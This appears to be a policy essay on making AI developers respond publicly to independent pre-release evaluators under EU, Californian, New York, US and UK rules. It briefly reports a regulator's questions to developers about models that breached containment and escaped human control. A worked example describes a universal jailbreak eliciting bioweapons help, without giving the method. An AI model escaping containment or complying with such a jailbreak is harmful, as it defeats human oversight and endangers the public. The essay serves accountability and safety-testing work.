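The Act also creates an advisory scientific panel. The Commission appointed its 60 independent experts in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The alert is advisory because the European Commission's *Article 90* provides only that the Commission "may" then use its powers.

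The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel to support an alert, which means 31 members if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office can then ask for more information. Once the alert is complete, the Office has two weeks to decide whether to act or close the alert.

The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for the Commission to obtain documents from a developer, but not when it closes an alert, the panel's most serious kind of warning. Adding the same requirement to the rule on alerts would extend this form of "comply or explain" to them without giving the panel any power over the office's decision.

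The panel's reported influence so far has come through questions to developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal information requests on 24 August. After a special meeting on 9 October, the panel contributed questions for further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which humans lost control of models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the companies had to say when models had breached containment, whether this affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. Answers to the last question could show whether the incidents led to repairs, and they would be better evidence if the Commission published them.

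### What signatories of the EU code promise

The code of practice describes one way to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company which follows the code meets its legal duties. The Georgetown research centre CSET calls this presumption a strong incentive to sign, though Meta still declined in 2025.

The rules on outside testing are in the code's safety chapter, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They apply to the most advanced models, and the drafters expected them to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test such a model before release unless one of two exceptions applies:

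- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. The developer makes this judgement, using benchmark scores and its knowledge of both models.
- The developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

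The second exception is easier to abuse. A developer could offer terms that no serious evaluator would accept and then say that nobody suitable came forward. It must justify the lack of an evaluator in a report to the AI Office, but that report is not due until the model goes on the market.

The requirements for that report are also the closest AI law comes to a duty to explain. The developer must describe how it decided to proceed, including "whether and how" input from outside evaluators informed the decision. It must also explain its choice of evaluator and attach any available reports, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. On a literal reading, a non-disclosure agreement that the developer drafted could limit what the regulator receives, though the developer must separately report all relevant test results.

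A signatory acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days after release if it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must give the reasons for proceeding but need not include the evaluators' reports. The AI Office might therefore read the developer's account of an evaluator's objection three weeks before it receives the evaluator's own report.

The public sees less than the AI Office does, because signatories publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary need only describe the results and safeguards at a high level. A developer could therefore overrule its evaluator and explain why to the AI Office without customers learning of the objection.

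The code protects publication better after a model's release than before it. Signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to models already on the market, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. A similar limit for pre-release tests would have to be much shorter to be useful.

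### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes a description of how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and how much outside evaluators took part.

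A developer can meet the law's reporting requirement by stating that no outsider took part. But it must also follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. If the framework promises an outside test of every major model, skipping a test could break the law. Voluntary promises therefore have some legal force, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to weaken them, for instance by adding "where appropriate".

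An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed them before the bill passed.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's law. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The reporting duty starts once something has gone wrong, and it gives evaluators no right to see a model or delay its release.

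### Proposals in Washington and London

Two federal proposals would each address a different gap. The first, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the US testing centre's tasks into law and raise its funding to $20 million, according to Transformer. It would also commission a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it more authority. The House Science Committee considered the bill in late June 2026. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but Transformer reports that the bill would mostly let it continue its current work, and developers could still ignore the results.

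The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, goes further on access. It would require leading developers to have a licensed auditor and authorise $100 million for the centre, which would license and oversee the auditors. Developers would not have to carry out an auditor's recommendations, just as governments do not have to follow a fiscal council's. The weakness is that, without a duty to respond publicly, a developer could file the audit and release the model the same day.

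The draft had little chance of passing when Transformer described it in July. Most Democrats considered its clause overriding state AI laws too broad, and its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately. With such a clause, the public could lose the reports it now gets from California, and it might never see the audits that replaced them.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated in late 2026 that international principles should come before a domestic AI bill. This order has some merit, since a British law could not have removed the American objection that led to UK AISI losing its access in September. But principles take time to negotiate and may leave out specifics such as a reply deadline. Until Parliament acts, developers will have no duty to respond to UK AISI.

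### A worked procedure for one release

The following illustrative procedure combines parts of existing rules. It allows 20 business days for testing, which is appropriate for most risks under the EU code. The table uses calendar days.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer gives the evaluator a near-final model, a version without safeguards and the planned terms of release |
| 1–28 | The evaluator tests the model and reports urgent faults as soon as it finds them |
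| 31 | The evaluator sends the developer a draft finding |
| 36 | The developer corrects factual errors and marks details that are too dangerous to publish |
| 39 | The evaluator issues its final recommendation, with a confidential annex |
| 46 | The developer publishes the recommendation and its answer |
| 51 | The evaluator checks any repairs on the version to be sold and publishes a short note |
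| 53 | The developer may release the model |

Suppose an evaluator needs six hours to find a universal jailbreak that gets the model to help with biological weapons. The evaluator recommends that the developer delay general release until the safeguard withstands 40 hours of expert attack. The public text includes the type of risk, the six-hour figure and the recommendation. The annex contains the wording of the attack and the model's replies, and goes only to the developer and a few named officials.

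The developer has to begin its answer with "accepted", "accepted in part" or "rejected". It writes "accepted in part" and says it will block the attack and sell only to vetted customers for now, but will not wait. On day 51 the evaluator reports that breaking the repaired safeguard took 25 hours. Two days later the developer releases the model to vetted customers. It has not done what the evaluator asked, but buyers and regulators can see the gap between 25 hours and 40, and the advice has narrowed the release.

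Two rules would keep either side from gaining by delay. The developer would have to wait at least seven days after answering the evaluator before releasing the model, so a late answer would postpone the launch. If the evaluator missed a deadline, the developer could record this and continue, because an evaluator that could stall indefinitely would have a veto. A regulator could fine a developer for failing to answer but not for rejecting the advice.

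EU law gives governments two months to answer their fiscal councils, which would be far too long for AI developers answering evaluators. Counted from day 39, the answer would be due around day 100, about 47 days after the release. Developers may have replaced the model by then. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July 2026 and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If an evaluator had issued a recommendation on 9 July, OpenAI could have waited until 9 September to answer, six days after releasing its newer model.

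Developers already set aside time for tests, but the procedure's steps after testing add up to 25 days, during which a competitor outside the procedure could get ahead. This delay would be easier to justify if the procedure applied to every leading developer selling in the same market, and only to major releases. For a minor update, the evaluator could have a few days to confirm that the code's first exception applies.

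Existing rules would need fairly small changes to make developers respond publicly to outside evaluators. Signatories to the EU code must already tell the AI Office how evaluators' input informed their deployment decision, so the code would need to require them to publish that account before release. California could require developers to include the evaluator's recommendation and their response in the report they already publish.

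### When the explanation is empty

A developer could answer every recommendation by writing that it "takes safety seriously and considers the remaining risk acceptable". An experienced respondent can easily write a long reply without stating a decision, as Spain's finance ministry did.

The required opening word prevents the simplest evasion. The form could then ask what the developer will change, by when, and which evidence led it to a different view. The evaluator should be able to publish a short response, as Spain's fiscal council did when a city relied on a disputed exclusion. California's law already forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so inventing a reason could break the law. On its own, that rule may encourage vagueness, because vague statements are hard to prove false, so the form has to ask for specifics.

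Some answers would still be poor, but I think the duty to answer would be worth having because it would create a dated record that a named company had rejected a named recommendation. A public buyer could act on that record even if it found the company's reasons unpersuasive.

### When the finding could help an attacker

Publishing a finding is most dangerous when the developer has rejected the recommendation and left the fault unrepaired, because attackers may learn that a weakness remains and roughly where to look. Putting the method in a confidential annex conceals its details, but attackers would still know that a method exists.

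The public text can be less specific in such cases. It might state that the evaluator broke a safeguard against serious misuse in under ten hours, without naming the safeguard. Customers can still compare models, and attackers learn little because they already know that UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

Access to the annex should also be limited, and the EU panel's rules offer a model. When the Commission obtains a developer's documents for the panel, only the member leading the task and the appointed contributors may see them, for a limited time and after the leading member has described the safeguards for handling them. A developer could also label everything embarrassing as dangerous, so an official who works for neither side should settle disputes about the annex's contents within the three days between the developer's comments and the final recommendation.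 If the official is unsure, the detail should stay secret, but the verdict should still be published.

### When developers choose the mildest examiner

A developer that controls the choice of evaluator can follow every required step and still learn little. The EU has begun to address this problem. In July 2026, its AI Office showed experts from 19 organisations a proposal to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Under the proposal, which may still change, the scores would cover evaluators' financial and managerial ties to developers.

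A minimum standard could improve detection even when developers choose their own evaluators. In the earlier example, three evaluators had an 80, 60 and 30 per cent chance of detecting a serious fault. If the standard excluded the weakest, a developer that deliberately chose the weaker of the other two would still face a 60 per cent chance of detection, and choosing between them at random would give 70 per cent. But this works only if the score measures how well evaluators find faults, since a firm can have excellent credentials and no financial ties and still run weak tests.

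Choosing a lenient country is harder when the duty depends on where a company sells. The EU Act covers models on the European market wherever the developer is based, so a developer can't avoid it by moving its head office. The developer could still launch elsewhere first and bring the model to Europe later, but then any objection would be published too late for people outside Europe. Large markets could make this less tempting by accepting one another's evaluations. A developer would then go through the procedure once, and could avoid it only by staying out of all those markets.

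Mutual acceptance would also be the best available response to a government that keeps its companies' models from foreign testers, as the White House did in September. Europe and Britain could accept a test by the US centre on condition that the centre published its recommendation and the developer responded to it. The centre could not have met that condition under the instruction that paused its public reports in June.
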